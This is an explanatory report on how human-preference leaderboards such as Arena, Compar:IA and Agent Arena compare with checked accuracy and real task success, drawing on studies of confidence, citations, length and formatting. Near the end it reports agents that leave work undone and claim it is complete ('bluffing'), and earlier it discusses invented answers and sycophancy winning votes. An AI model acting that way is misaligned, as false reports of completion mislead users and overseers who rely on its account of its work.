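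**The UK and the US.** Age, country, education and ethnicity together explain about 1% of how people judge. Yet DeepSeek's models and the flagship of Qwen, Alibaba's model family, ranked three to four places higher in the US than in the UK, while Claude Opus and OpenAI's chat models ranked three to four places higher in the UK. Prolific describes the DeepSeek and Qwen models as stronger on substance and the others as stronger on style. Small differences in preference can change rankings. If Americans chose a model 52% of the time against an equal rival and Britons 50%, knowing someone's country would hardly help predict their vote, but the difference would be 14 points on Arena's scale, enough to pass several closely ranked models.

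Prolific also built a "taste board", which removes the estimated effects of sycophancy, length and unfounded confidence from each model's score. The result correlates 0.99 with the ordinary ranking, and the top four places stayed the same, but Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 5th to 10th and GPT-5.2 Chat rose from 10th to 7th. The adjustment leaves out headers and bold text, the formatting that mattered most on Compar:IA.

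### Confidence and admitted ignorance

Regressions can't settle whether people like confident answers or whether good answers happen to sound confident. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) varied confidence deliberately. They gave five chatbots either no extra instruction or a hidden one to answer cautiously, assertively, in simple words or in complex language. One group of crowdworkers rated the quality of the 1,500 answers, and another marked their errors, with instructions to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers then checked about 300 of the answers themselves, leaving out refusals.

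| Instruction | Answers with factual errors, by crowdworkers | By the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers marked fewer errors in assertive answers, while the researchers found more. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the instruction changed the content as well as the tone. Cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. The researchers' percentages also rest on about 60 answers per instruction, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is only a few answers. The evidence for the drop in errors marked by crowdworkers is stronger. Their error rate for assertive answers was less than a third of their rate for cautious ones. Assertiveness also correlated with the quality ratings, at 0.68.

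The crowdworkers might have missed the errors. In *Fool Me, Fool Me*, Bar-Or Nirman, Weizman and Azaria (2024) ruled this out by telling people what was false. They recruited 300 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and ran four experiments in which each person saw five pairs of ChatGPT answers and chose one answer from each pair.

In the first two experiments, both answers had the same text, but one had true statements bolded and underlined and false ones greyed and crossed out. In the other two, the question was about an event too recent for ChatGPT to know. One answer admitted this and the other made something up, and the instructions said so. Two of the experiments also had a second stage, where people had to say whether a sentence from their chosen answer was true and wait 30 seconds if they got it wrong.

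| Choice | Second stage | People | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked or unmarked text | No | 74 | 60% chose unmarked |
| Marked or unmarked text | Yes | 75 | 51% chose unmarked |
| Admission or invention | No | 71 | 70% chose invention |
| Admission or invention | Yes | 80 | 68% chose invention |

The first result is weaker than it looks. People said the unmarked version was neater, so they may have been rejecting the crossed-out text and not the information. The statistical test also treated each person's five choices as independent. If people mostly repeated their choice, the 60% could be chance. The preference for invented answers is large enough to survive that objection, and it hardly changed when people had to check a sentence. (One table, which breaks the third experiment down by gender, swaps the two labels, but the rest of the paper agrees on which answer people preferred.)

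The participants had no use for the answers. Someone who needed the information might care more that it was invented, and participants did rate accuracy as more important than confidence. Still, Arena visitors who type a question to see what happens are in much the same position, and votes from real users suggest the same dislike of admitted limits. In *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo rate answers from 2023 Arena battles on 29 properties and estimated how much each property helped an answer win. Admitting limits was among the least popular properties in most kinds of conversation.

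Li and colleagues also found that voters punish serious mistakes. They estimated that, all else equal, an answer with fewer severe errors than its rival would win 63% of the time. An answer with fewer moderate errors would win 52% of the time, and one with fewer minor errors 49%.

### Citations that don't support the claim

Citations let readers check an answer, but few may do so. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 12,652 votes on models that search the web. Answers with more citations won more often. For about 800 conversations, they had a language model compare each cited page with the claim it was supposed to support. Voters rewarded irrelevant citations (coefficient 0.273) about as much as citations that supported the claim (0.285). Citations that contradicted the claim had no clear effect.

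Miroyan and colleagues stress that this is a correlation. An answer with more irrelevant citations probably also makes more claims, and voters may like the claims. For the experiment in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) showed people a commercial chatbot's answers with zero, one or five citations, some relevant and some random, and asked how much they trusted each answer. Citations increased trust even when they were random. People who checked the citations trusted the answers less, but they chose whether to check, so they may already have been more suspicious.

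Voters who know the subject respond differently to citations and length. *SciArena* (2025) describes a platform where researchers compare answers about scientific literature. The researchers preferred answers whose citations supported the claims, and the coefficient for length was 0.141, against 0.33 on Search Arena. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12,249 of these comparisons, made by 102 researchers. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of citations lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points, while drawing on a wider range of sources raised it by 1.8. Length had no significant effect. Another 169 comparisons by PhD-level annotators showed the same pattern for citations. The questions also differ from Search Arena's, so the difference in results can't be attributed to the voters alone.

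Search Arena also ran a controlled experiment on live voters. It entered Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in the ordinary text arena with and without web search, and hid the citations so they couldn't sway voters. In 544 battles between the two versions, 26% of votes went to the version with search, 28% to the version without, and the rest were ties. On factual questions, though, voters preferred the version with search, probably because its information was more precise or more current.

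Experiments on length have been harder to design. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), people chose the better of two AI-written answers 66.9% of the time, but the better answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of the pairs. The researchers then had the same people compare the excellent answers with new ones that a model had been asked to write at greater length. They warn that their analysis of the two rounds can't separate a bias towards length from a preference for substance. A model asked to write more will often add content too.

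### When a shifted vote shifts a rank

A feature can influence votes in every battle without changing the ranking, because its effect on a model's score depends on how much more the model uses it than its opponents do. Compar:IA estimates that a standard deviation more bold text goes with 11% higher odds of winning. If bold text causes the whole difference, a model that uses a standard deviation more of it than its opponents in every battle gains 18 points. A model that uses as much bold text as its opponents on average gains nothing overall, because bold text wins it some battles and loses it others.

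How much an 18-point gain matters depends on how close the competing models' scores are. On Arena's text board in November 2026, 26 points separated first place from tenth, so a gain of 18 could move a model from near the bottom of the top ten to near the top. The same gain would not change the order of two models 200 points apart. For the same reason, two sets of scores can be highly correlated even when some models' ranks differ greatly. Adjusting Compar:IA's scores for formatting alone produced scores that had a correlation of 0.985 with the originals, yet Mistral Small fell from 9th to 33rd.

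The closer two models are, the more a small advantage in presentation can decide between them. In a personal analysis of about 98,000 Arena battles from 2025, Liu (2026) predicted winners from 11 features such as word count and bold text, without using the content of the answers. The method ranked a random winning answer above a random losing one 65.6% of the time overall and 58.5% of the time when the two models had similar win rates, compared with 50% by chance. Predicting from only the models' identities gave 53% in those close battles. Liu's conclusion that the top of the leaderboard has become a "beauty pageant" goes too far, because presentation accounted for only about 4% of the variation in votes, and the longer answer in a given battle may also have been the better one.

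HUMAINE offers some evidence of the same trend over time. Prolific found that the share of votes going to a less effective but longer or more flattering answer rose from 6.6% in mid-2025 towards 9% in 2026, although newer models did not flatter more than older ones. Prolific attributes the rise to models becoming more alike in substance, so that presentation decides more votes.

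## How preference rankings compare with checked correctness

If presentation can move a model several places, a higher-ranked model isn't necessarily more accurate. Two studies from the summer of 2026 tested how closely rankings match accuracy, and their results seem to conflict. Arena checked the facts in real answers and found that the models people prefer are only slightly more truthful. Two researchers in Germany had AI judges compare answers to exam-style questions, and the resulting ranking nearly matched the ranking by number of correct answers.

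### Arena's check of two million claims

In July 2026 Arena introduced the optional ranking that gives factual accuracy a weight of 25%. To build it, Arena randomly sampled about 130,000 battles from its text board and 40,000 from its search board, and audited both answers in each battle.

The audit first splits an answer into individual claims and keeps those that someone could check on the web. A president's age is checkable, but an opinion on whether the president is doing a good job is not, nor are details about a character invented for a story. Search agents, which are AI programs that look things up by themselves, then estimate the probability that each claim is true. Arena adjusts these estimates using a set of claims whose truth is already established, so that about 80% of the claims given an 80% probability are true.

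If t_A and t_B are the average probabilities for the two answers, A's result in the battle is

1 / (1 + e^(−(t_A − t_B)/T))

Two equally truthful answers get half a win each, and the more truthful answer gets a larger share of the win as the gap widens. Arena sets the constant T so that these results vary as much as human votes do. Because most votes are outright wins or losses, T has to turn modest differences in truthfulness into fairly decisive results.

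Many answers contain no checkable claims, and Arena needed a rule for them.

| Which answers make checkable claims | Factuality result |
|---|---|
| Both | The formula above |
| One, and its claims are true on the whole | Tie |
| One, and its claims are false on the whole | Loss for the answer that made them |
| Neither | None, though the human vote still counts |

Arena wanted the factuality score to capture only the harm of confident misstatements, so an answer can never lose on that score by making no claims. Arena relies on human votes to penalise empty answers.

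In 76% of the text battles, at least one answer made a checkable claim. Answers averaged five claims each, and 87% of the claims were true. If errors were independent, about half of answers with five claims would contain at least one false claim. Many of these errors are probably trivial, since Arena calls its checking "very pedantic". The checkers' standard can also be wrong. Arena's help page gives "The Eiffel Tower is 330 meters tall" as an example of incorrect information, but the tower has been that tall since it got a new antenna in 2022.

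### The combined ranking

Arena fits one score per model to the human votes and the factuality results together, with weights of 75% and 25%. With only two models, the fitted win rate is simply the weighted average. Suppose A wins 54% of the votes against B but averages only 40% on factuality. The combined win rate is

0.75 × 54% + 0.25 × 40% = 50.5%

so A stays just ahead. It would fall behind if its factuality average dropped below 38%. A 54% win rate is about what separates first place from tenth on the text board, so this weight is enough to reorder the top of the board, but it would rarely affect models that are hundreds of points apart.

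Arena gave accuracy a 25% weight so that an inaccurate model could not reach the top, while popularity still counted for most of the score. If accuracy were the whole score, a model's best strategy would be to make no checkable claims.

As the factuality weight rises, OpenAI's GPT models and SpaceXAI's Grok models gain points or hold steady, while Anthropic's Claude models and Google's Gemini models lose points or hold steady. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 lose many points. Most open models also lose points, though some, including Mistral Medium 3.5, do not.

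Newer models were not always more factual. Arena found that OpenAI was the only company whose flagship models had steadily improved in both preference and factuality. Google's most factual models were still the Gemini 2.5 series from 2025, and xAI's Grok 4 was more factual than the Grok 4.1 models that followed it. The models were least accurate on legal and government questions.

These patterns are as of July 2026. Arena has since added Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and other models to the text board, according to its changelog.

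Most of the models that people liked best lost points as the factuality weight rose. Some of this was bound to happen, because a group chosen for being at the top of one measure will usually sit lower on any other measure that agrees with it imperfectly. The relationship between preference and factuality scores across all the models is more informative. Arena found a weak positive correlation and called the two signals "largely orthogonal", meaning that knowing one tells you little about the other.

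### Rankings made without the answer key

Remeli and Hardt (2026), in *Correct Looks Better*, asked whether comparing answers in pairs can recover a ranking by accuracy. They took five benchmarks with known answers and removed the options from the multiple-choice questions, so models had to write their own answers. They then showed pairs of these answers to a judge that didn't have the answer key, fitted Bradley-Terry scores to its choices, and compared the resulting ranking with the accuracy ranking.

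All the judges were language models, prompted to choose the answer they were more confident was correct and warned that either might be wrong. Arena does not give its voters these instructions.

The table uses Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they order half of all pairs of models differently, and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The judges were OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b, OpenAI's stronger reasoning model o3, and Microsoft's small phi-4.

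| Benchmark | Questions | Models ranked | gpt-oss-20b | o3 | phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Hard questions in many subjects | 12 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 10 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.51 |
| GSM8K | School maths word problems | 27 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.59 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | A mix of reasoning tasks | 13 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| SimpleQA | Obscure facts | 11 | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.16 |

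With gpt-oss-20b as the judge, 6 to 9% of model pairs were in the wrong order on four of the benchmarks. The paper's reported Spearman correlation of 0.9 applies to those four. On SimpleQA, about 20% of pairs were in the wrong order.

The judge, gpt-oss-20b, also had its lowest accuracy on SimpleQA, where it answered 4.9% of the questions correctly. Its comparisons still ranked the models far better than chance. When it instead marked each answer as correct or incorrect, 38% of pairs were in the wrong order. Someone who can't name the winner of an obscure prize may still be able to tell which of two names is more plausible. But phi-4, whose accuracy was about as low, ranked the models in a nearly random order on SimpleQA, so a weak judge can't be relied on.

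Remeli and Hardt also corrected the scores for length, formatting and the judge's preference for models from its own company, and the rankings barely changed. This is surprising because in about 58% of the pairs both answers were right or both were wrong, so the judge had to choose on something other than correctness.

When the comparison used only pairs in which neither answer was more correct than the other, the average tau fell from 0.80 to 0.68, which is still high. The more accurate model tended to win even on these pairs.

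One reason for the judge's choices was a fault that Remeli and Hardt call echo, where a model gives its answer and then keeps going, repeating a sentence or inventing further questions. On BIG-Bench Hard, 65% of answers had an echo. GPT-4o never produced one, while Qwen3 0.6B, a very small model, did so 98% of the time. To test whether echo caused the judge's choices, Remeli and Hardt took 500 pairs in which neither answer had an echo and added one to a single answer in each pair. Before the change, the judge, o3, chose the first answer 65% of the time. That fell to 29% when the echo was added to the first answer and rose to 81% when it was added to the second. In 108 pairs where exactly one answer was right, adding an echo made no clear difference.

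In this experiment, appearance mostly helped the ranking because the weakest models also wrote the messiest answers. The leading models on Arena are unlikely to repeat themselves like that. Their answers differ in length, tone and layout, and the more accurate model may not have the more attractive style.

### How both results can be true

When two models are almost equally accurate, a small advantage in style can put the less accurate one first. A wider gap is harder to overturn, and some arithmetic shows how much harder. Suppose A answers 70% of questions correctly and B 60%, independently of each other. Then the four possible outcomes are

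| Outcome | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| Only A is right | 0.7 × 0.4 = 28% |
| Only B is right | 0.3 × 0.6 = 18% |
| Both are right | 0.7 × 0.6 = 42% |
| Both are wrong | 0.3 × 0.4 = 12% |

Suppose judges pick the right answer 90% of the time when only one is right. That gives A

0.28 × 90% + 0.18 × 10% = 27%

of all votes. The other 54% of questions, where correctness can't separate the answers, decide the rest. If judges flip a coin on them, A gets another 27% and wins 54% of the votes overall. If B's style is more appealing and wins those questions 55 to 45, A's total drops to 51.3%. At 60 to 40 it drops to 48.6%, and the less accurate model ranks first, although the judges almost always noticed which answer was right.

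The general formula is

A's win rate = 1/2 + g (r − 1/2) − s t

A ranks first as long as g(r − 1/2) is larger than st. Here g is A's lead in accuracy, r is how often judges pick the right answer when only one is right, s is the share of questions on which both answers are right or both are wrong, and t is how far B's share of the votes on those questions exceeds one half. In the example, g = 0.1, r = 0.9 and s = 0.54.

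The lead in accuracy matters most. The next table keeps r at 0.9 and changes only the two models.

| Accuracy of A and B | A's win rate if style is equal | A's win rate if B's style wins 60 to 40 | Style advantage B needs to draw level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 30% | 74.0% | 70.6% | None is enough |
| 70% and 60% | 54.0% | 48.6% | 57 to 43 |
| 71% and 70% | 50.4% | 44.6% | 51 to 49 |

Votes put models in the right order regardless of style when the gap between them is as large as in the first row, but almost any difference in style decides the order when the gap is as small as in the last row.

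Style affects the win rate more when voters notice fewer errors. With r = 0.74, the rate for voters on Arena's maths prompts, A's win rate in the middle row falls to 52.4%, and B ties A if it wins 54% of the votes on the other questions. Based on LMSYS's estimate, longer answers alone could give B that advantage. Voters can't always check an answer, and many people in experiments chose one they had been told was made up, so r may be well below 0.74 on some kinds of question.

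Style also matters more when models make the same mistakes. If B is right only on questions that A also gets right, s rises from 0.54 to 0.90, and a style advantage of 55 to 45 is enough to put B ahead. Leading models probably do answer many of the same questions correctly, because much of what people ask is now easy for all of them.

Remeli and Hardt's results fit this formula well. Their models were far apart, their judges were trying to pick the correct answer, and style mostly favoured the more accurate model, which makes t negative. On Arena, g is small among the top models, and t can be positive or negative.

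### What the two studies measured differently

Remeli and Hardt's initial list ran from Qwen3 0.6B, which is small enough to run on a phone, to Claude Opus 4. The models they ranked scored between 4% and 54% on SimpleQA. They also dropped models until no two were within one percentage point of each other in accuracy, which removed the hardest comparisons. On GSM8K, putting the dropped models back lowered tau only from 0.85 to 0.82, so the filter matters less than the overall range.

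Every model Arena names in its report on the audit came out in 2025 or 2026. The models are closer together, and a narrow range lowers a correlation even if the underlying relationship is the same. If two measures have a correlation of r across a wide range of models, then among models with only a fraction u of the original spread it falls to

r u / √(1 − r² + r² u²)

provided that the relationship is linear and the scatter around it is even. With r = 0.9 and a quarter of the spread, the result is 0.46. Random error in the factuality scores would lower it further. Neither explains why one company's models should tend to gain from the factuality weight and another's to lose, so part of the disagreement is probably a real difference between what voters reward and what the fact-checkers reward.

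**Closed and open questions.** Every question in *Correct Looks Better* has one right answer. On Arena, a quarter of text battles contain no checkable claim in either answer, presumably including most requests for stories and small talk. These battles count towards a model's preference score but not its factuality score. Writing good limericks, for example, raises only the preference score, which weakens the correlation between the two scores even if voters judge factual answers perfectly. Remeli and Hardt leave open whether their result extends to open-ended requests.

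Arena measures factuality as the share of an answer's claims that are true, which isn't the same as whether the answer is right. If a user asks for the capital of Australia, one model might reply that it is Canberra, that the city was founded in 1913 and that 300,000 people live there. The population figure is too low, so two of the three claims are true. Another model might reply that it isn't sure, but that Australia has six states. Its only claim is true, so it scores higher on factuality, while a benchmark would give the point to the first model. A voter who sensibly prefers the first answer therefore lowers the agreement between votes and factuality.

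The measure also misses some failures. A program that crashes may contain no false statements about the world, and programming makes up a large part of what people ask on Arena. The measure can also penalize answers that tell the user more, because a long answer with ten claims has more chances to include a false one than a short answer with two. Arena gives this as one reason the two scores differ.

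**Admitting ignorance.** On SimpleQA, Remeli and Hardt measured accuracy only on questions a model tried to answer, and left out pairs in which either model had declined. The Claude models declined between 36% and 62% of the time. Arena keeps such answers and never penalises them on factuality. How declined answers are counted can change which model looks more accurate. The technology news site The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 5 scored 7 points higher than Opus 4.8 on AA-Omniscience, another test of factual knowledge, but that its hallucination rate also rose 14 points to 50%, because it answered more often when it was unsure.

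*Correct Looks Better* shows that pairwise choices and a Bradley-Terry fit can recover an accuracy ranking without an answer key. It does not directly test Arena's voters, because language models made all of the roughly 260,000 judgments behind its main results. Those models read every answer to the end and were instructed to look for correctness, but they have biases of their own. Arena reported in September 2026 that AI judges prefer their own answers 70% more often than people do. Correcting for such favouritism made little difference to Remeli and Hardt's rankings, but the models they ranked were further apart than the leading models on Arena are.

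### Evidence from human votes

The harshest estimate of voters' judgment comes from Surge AI, which sells human-labelled data to AI developers. Its staff reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one case, the voter chose an answer that said a 9-inch round cake tin is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The round tin has an area of about 64 square inches and the rectangular one 117.

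Surge AI's business depends on persuading developers that paid, trained judges are better than anonymous volunteers. Its post doesn't explain how it chose the votes or whether a tie counted as a disagreement. A sample of 500 has a margin of error of about 4 points either way, so the sample's size is a smaller problem than how it was chosen. Other researchers, also using small samples, found 68% agreement between experts and voters on Search Arena, and 73% to 83% between Berkeley students and voters on Arena. Agreement doesn't establish correctness, though, and Miroyan and colleagues don't treat the answer a Search Arena user preferred as the correct one. But if Surge AI's figure covered only votes that picked a winner, voters would be doing no better than chance, and it would be hard to explain why their rankings agree with any outside test.

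Preference rankings and checked correctness agree to some extent. The table gives the Spearman correlations that Zilinskas and colleagues found between Compar:IA's unadjusted ranking and their seven capability benchmarks.

| Test | Models in both | Correlation with users' ranking |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 32 | 0.75 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index (many tests combined) | 38 | 0.72 |
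| FrontierMath (advanced maths) | 13 | 0.70 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (visual puzzles) | 10 | 0.54 |
| LiveBench (regularly updated mixed questions) | 17 | 0.42 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 12 | 0.41 |
| Aider Polyglot (programming in several languages) | 10 | 0.38 |

The figures based on few models are very uncertain. With 10 models, a correlation of 0.38 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.8, so the table doesn't show that votes agree less with programming tests than with science tests.

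The GPQA figure is the easiest to compare with Remeli and Hardt's. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a Spearman correlation of 0.75 means that slightly more than one pair of models in five is in the wrong order. When AI judges compared answers to the GPQA questions themselves, about one pair in eleven was in the wrong order. Part of this difference must come from the questions, since French users were voting on their own prompts, not on graduate-level science. Models that do well on science exams tend to be good at many other things, which is enough to produce a fairly high correlation even if voters never check a fact.

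Zilinskas and colleagues also compared the French ranking with Arena's, which comes from votes cast on a different site and largely in different languages. Across 49 models, the correlation between the two unadjusted rankings was 0.79, only slightly higher than the correlation between the French ranking and scores on a science exam.

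## How preference compares with getting a task done

Checking whether a model's answers are correct doesn't show how useful they are for getting a task done. To measure that, researchers have to observe people at work. Only a few studies do this and also record which tool people preferred or how much they believed the tool helped.

### What people believed and what they achieved

For *The RealHumanEval* (2024), Mozannar, Chen and colleagues had 243 programmers solve short Python problems in a web editor. Some worked without AI, some with a model that completed their code as they typed, and others with a chatbot beside the editor. The researchers measured how many problems each person finished and how long they took. As signs of preference, they counted how often people accepted a suggestion or copied code from the chat.

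In one study, models with higher scores on coding benchmarks made programmers more productive, but large gaps in scores did not bring proportionally large gaps in productivity. Signs of preference, such as how often programmers accepted a model's suggestions, did not correlate with productivity. The study compared only seven models, which is too few to measure such a correlation well, and all of them are now obsolete. Accepting a suggestion is also weaker evidence of preference than a vote, since a programmer may accept a line and then rewrite it.

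METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, compared how much time programmers thought AI saved them with how long their tasks took in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI on each one. They expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39% longer. Most of the developers kept using the study's AI code editor after it ended, perhaps because it made the work less tiring.

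METR started a second round in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026, in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. Developers returning from the first study now took about 18% less time with AI (from 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). METR thought these figures probably understated the benefit, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some stayed out of the study, and others held back the tasks where they expected AI to help most. Some also ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to time individual tasks. METR concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up more than in early 2025, but that it could no longer measure by how much with this design.

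The same gap between belief and result has appeared outside programming. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey. Students who practised maths with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot solved 48% more practice problems correctly than students without one, but scored 17% lower on the later exam, taken without AI. They didn't notice that they had learned less. A version that gave hints instead of answers removed the harm, but its users wrongly believed they had done better on the exam than the others.

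These students and developers had far more contact with the AI than someone who votes on an Arena answer, yet their beliefs about its effect were wrong. To judge that effect, they had to compare what happened with what would have happened without AI, which they never saw. It is easier to judge whether a finished piece of work is what you asked for.

### Computer Agent Arena

*Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked people which of two agents was better and whether each had done the job. The agents operate a computer by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. A user sets up a Windows or Ubuntu desktop in the cloud and types a task, such as posting a CV to a Slack channel. Two anonymous agents attempt the task at the same time on identical machines. The user watches recordings of both, votes for one or declares a tie, and separately marks whether each agent was correct.

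The researchers collected 3,418 votes and kept 2,201, from 1,058 people, most of them paid participants whom they recruited through Prolific. They discarded duplicate and off-topic tasks and dropped agents that users judged correct less than 10% of the time in their first 100 votes. The scores come from a Bradley-Terry fit, as on Arena. These are nine of the 12 agents:

| Agent | Score | Votes | Judged correct |
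|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1,167 | 416 | 52.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1,140 | 507 | 52.3% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 (ByteDance) | 1,092 | 533 | 49.9% |
| Operator (OpenAI) | 1,064 | 511 | 37.4% |
| CoAct-1 | 1,043 | 110 | 41.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1,023 | 425 | 35.8% |
| GPT-5 | 1,002 | 108 | 34.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 837 | 432 | 8.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 829 | 377 | 11.8% |

The paper reports "striking ranking reversals" between its ranking from user votes and the rankings on static benchmarks, which have fixed tasks. Operator and UI-TARS took the top two places on two web-browsing benchmarks and Claude 3.7 Sonnet came third, but users preferred Claude 3.7 Sonnet to both. CoAct-1, which writes code and calls other software as well as clicking, had a reported record score of 60.1% on OSWorld-Verified, a set of desktop tasks that a script checks, but it came fifth in the user votes.

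Preference and user-judged correctness rank the agents almost identically. Across the 12 agents, the rank correlation between preference score and share judged correct is about 0.96. Of the 64 pairs of agents without tied scores, the two measures order only four differently, and the agents in each of those four pairs are close on at least one measure.

The benchmarks differ from the arena in their tasks as well as in who judges the result, so the reversals don't show that people prefer agents that fail. Users' requests averaged about 17 words and often left out details or had no single right answer. When Wang and colleagues split 1,000 of the tasks into those that resembled OSWorld's and those that didn't, Claude 3.7 Sonnet led in both groups, but UI-TARS did better on the OSWorld-like tasks than on the others. This is again an effect of the prompt population, and it would exist even if a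 script had graded every task.

The correlation of 0.96 probably overstates how closely preference follows real success, since the same person gave both verdicts after watching the same recordings. Someone who liked an agent may have been more willing to call its work correct, just as people in Prolific's study rated everything to match one overall impression. When three other people labelled 100 of the recordings, their agreement was 0.78 for correctness and 0.72 for preference, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. So the verdicts were fairly consistent, but people who watch the same recording can all miss the same fault, and some of CoAct-1's errors happened in code that the recording didn't show.

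Users rewarded some things besides correctness. In a close reading of 100 cases, the researchers found that users sometimes preferred an agent that failed but understood the request, made progress or tried to fix its own mistakes. Agents that asked the user one or two questions won more often than agents that asked none or many, but this is a correlation, since the agents chose when to ask. When both agents were correct, users didn't consistently favour the one that was faster or took fewer steps.

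The separate question about correctness also shows whether a model got the task right, which votes don't. Claude Sonnet 4's score implies that it would beat GPT-4.1 in 87% of comparisons, but only the last column of the table shows that it failed nearly half of its tasks.

### How Agent Arena scores a model

Agent Arena, which Arena launched on 4 June 2026, has one AI agent work on a user's task instead of asking the user to vote between two answers. The user submits the task in Agent Mode, and the agent works on it with tools such as web search, a file editor and a command line. Arena picks the agent's main model at random and doesn't reveal its name, even after the user gives feedback.

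Agent sessions are much longer than a typical chat. In one week, Arena recorded 160,480 tasks in 128,244 sessions, which averaged about 16.5 tool calls each. Users downloaded files more than 50,000 times. Writing code was the largest category of task at 17.5%, followed by research, planning and work with images or video, each at 10 to 11%. Most opening messages asked the agent to do a whole piece of work. After the first response, users tightened their control of the agent about twice as often as they loosened it, according to Arena's *Empowering Users to Get More Done With Agent Mode*.

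The board began with five signals. Since the revision of 18 November, the headline score has been the plain average of four:

| Signal | What raises the score | Whose verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Task completion | The user's last click on a task is "approve" and not "disapprove" | The user's |
| Praise vs complaint | The user's messages during a task contain more explicit praise than complaint | The user's |
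| Steerability | The user accepts or builds on the agent's responses and doesn't have to keep correcting them | The user's |
| Bash reliability | Few commands fail through the agent's own mistakes | An AI judge's |

The fifth, tool hallucination, counted attempts to use tools that don't exist. Arena also tracks other behaviour that doesn't enter the score.

Each signal gives a session an outcome, Y. For task completion, for example, Y could be 1 for an approval and 0 for a disapproval. A model's score on the signal is its treatment effect, meaning how much better or worse the average outcome would be if that model ran every session than if Arena drew a model at random for each one, with equal chances for all:

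τ(m) = E[ Y(m) ] − (1/M) Σ E[ Y(m′) ]

Y(m) is the outcome a session would have if model m ran it, E is the average over sessions, M is the number of models, and the sum runs over all of them. Nobody sees how one session would have gone under every model, but because a random draw assigns the models, the sessions assigned to m are a fair sample of all sessions, and their average outcome estimates E[Y(m)]. As it does with battles, Arena weights each session by the inverse of its model's chance of being drawn, and it gives recent sessions more weight. The method can also compare other parts of an agent, such as its tools or instructions, but for now only the main model varies.

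Suppose three models complete 70%, 60% and 50% of their tasks. The average is 60%, so their effects, measured from that average, are +10, 0 and −10 points. If a fourth model completes 80%, the average rises to 65% and the first three effects fall to +5, −5 and −15, although those models' completion rates haven't changed. The gaps between them stay the same, so adding a model can't reverse the order of two older ones. Adding a model can reverse their order on a vote-based board, because win rates depend on the opponents.

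In August, Claude Opus 5 (High) ranked first in Arena's overall agent scores at +12.19% (Arena, 2026). A later version of Arena's board had Claude Opus 5.5 (Max) first at +20.35%. The two scores aren't comparable because the pool of models had changed and Arena had redefined two of the signals.

### Why the definitions of the signals matter

Until 30 September, steerability measured only how often a model fixed a mistake after the user corrected it. Suppose users correct model A in 10 of 100 tasks and it fixes the mistake in 6, while they correct model B in 40 of 100 tasks and it fixes the mistake in 28. Model B would have scored higher on the old measure, 70% to 60%, although it left mistakes unfixed in 12 tasks and model A in only 4. Arena now scores every response it can judge, so getting things right the first time counts, and it penalises repeated corrections more heavily.

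The bash signal had a similar fault. It measured how many attempts an agent needed to recover from a failed command, so a model that never failed earned no credit. Since 12 October it has counted failures per command, and Arena reported that many models' positions shifted as a result. (Arena's help page (2026) still describes both signals partly in their old form.)

Task completion has a different weakness. It counts only the tasks on which someone clicked a button, and the random draw can't make those tasks comparable. Suppose models A and B each finish 60 of 100 tasks, and users click "approve" on half of the finished ones. Users also click "disapprove" on half of A's 40 failures, but B's failures are so discouraging that only 10 users click it and the rest close the window. A then has 30 approvals out of 50 clicks, or 60%, and B has 30 out of 40, or 75%.

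Arena also switches a session to another model if a response looks likely to fail and break the session. This helps the user but can distort the comparison. Unless each of these sessions counts towards the model first drawn for it, the results may understate how often some models break sessions.

The board is another measure of user satisfaction because three of its four signals are users' reactions, so Arena's claim that it "tells us the downstream utility" of agents is too strong. It is still better informed than a vote on two chat answers. Someone who approves a website in Agent Mode has probably opened it, tried the buttons and asked for changes. They have also judged it against their needs rather than a rival's version, so an approval is closer to an absolute verdict.

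But the user still judges the work within the session, and may approve a spreadsheet formula that breaks next month or a market report that cites an invented source. The user also sees only one agent's work, whereas in a battle the other answer sometimes exposes a mistake. Arena found that agents occasionally leave part of a job undone and present it as complete, which it calls "bluffing". A user who believes the claim will click "approve", so bluffing can raise the task completion signal. Arena's separate Alignment Index counts false claims of this kind. Bash reliability is the only signal in the headline score that doesn't depend on the user's opinion, but it measures how cleanly the agent worked, and an agent can run every command without error while building the wrong thing.

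### The text board and the agent board on the same day

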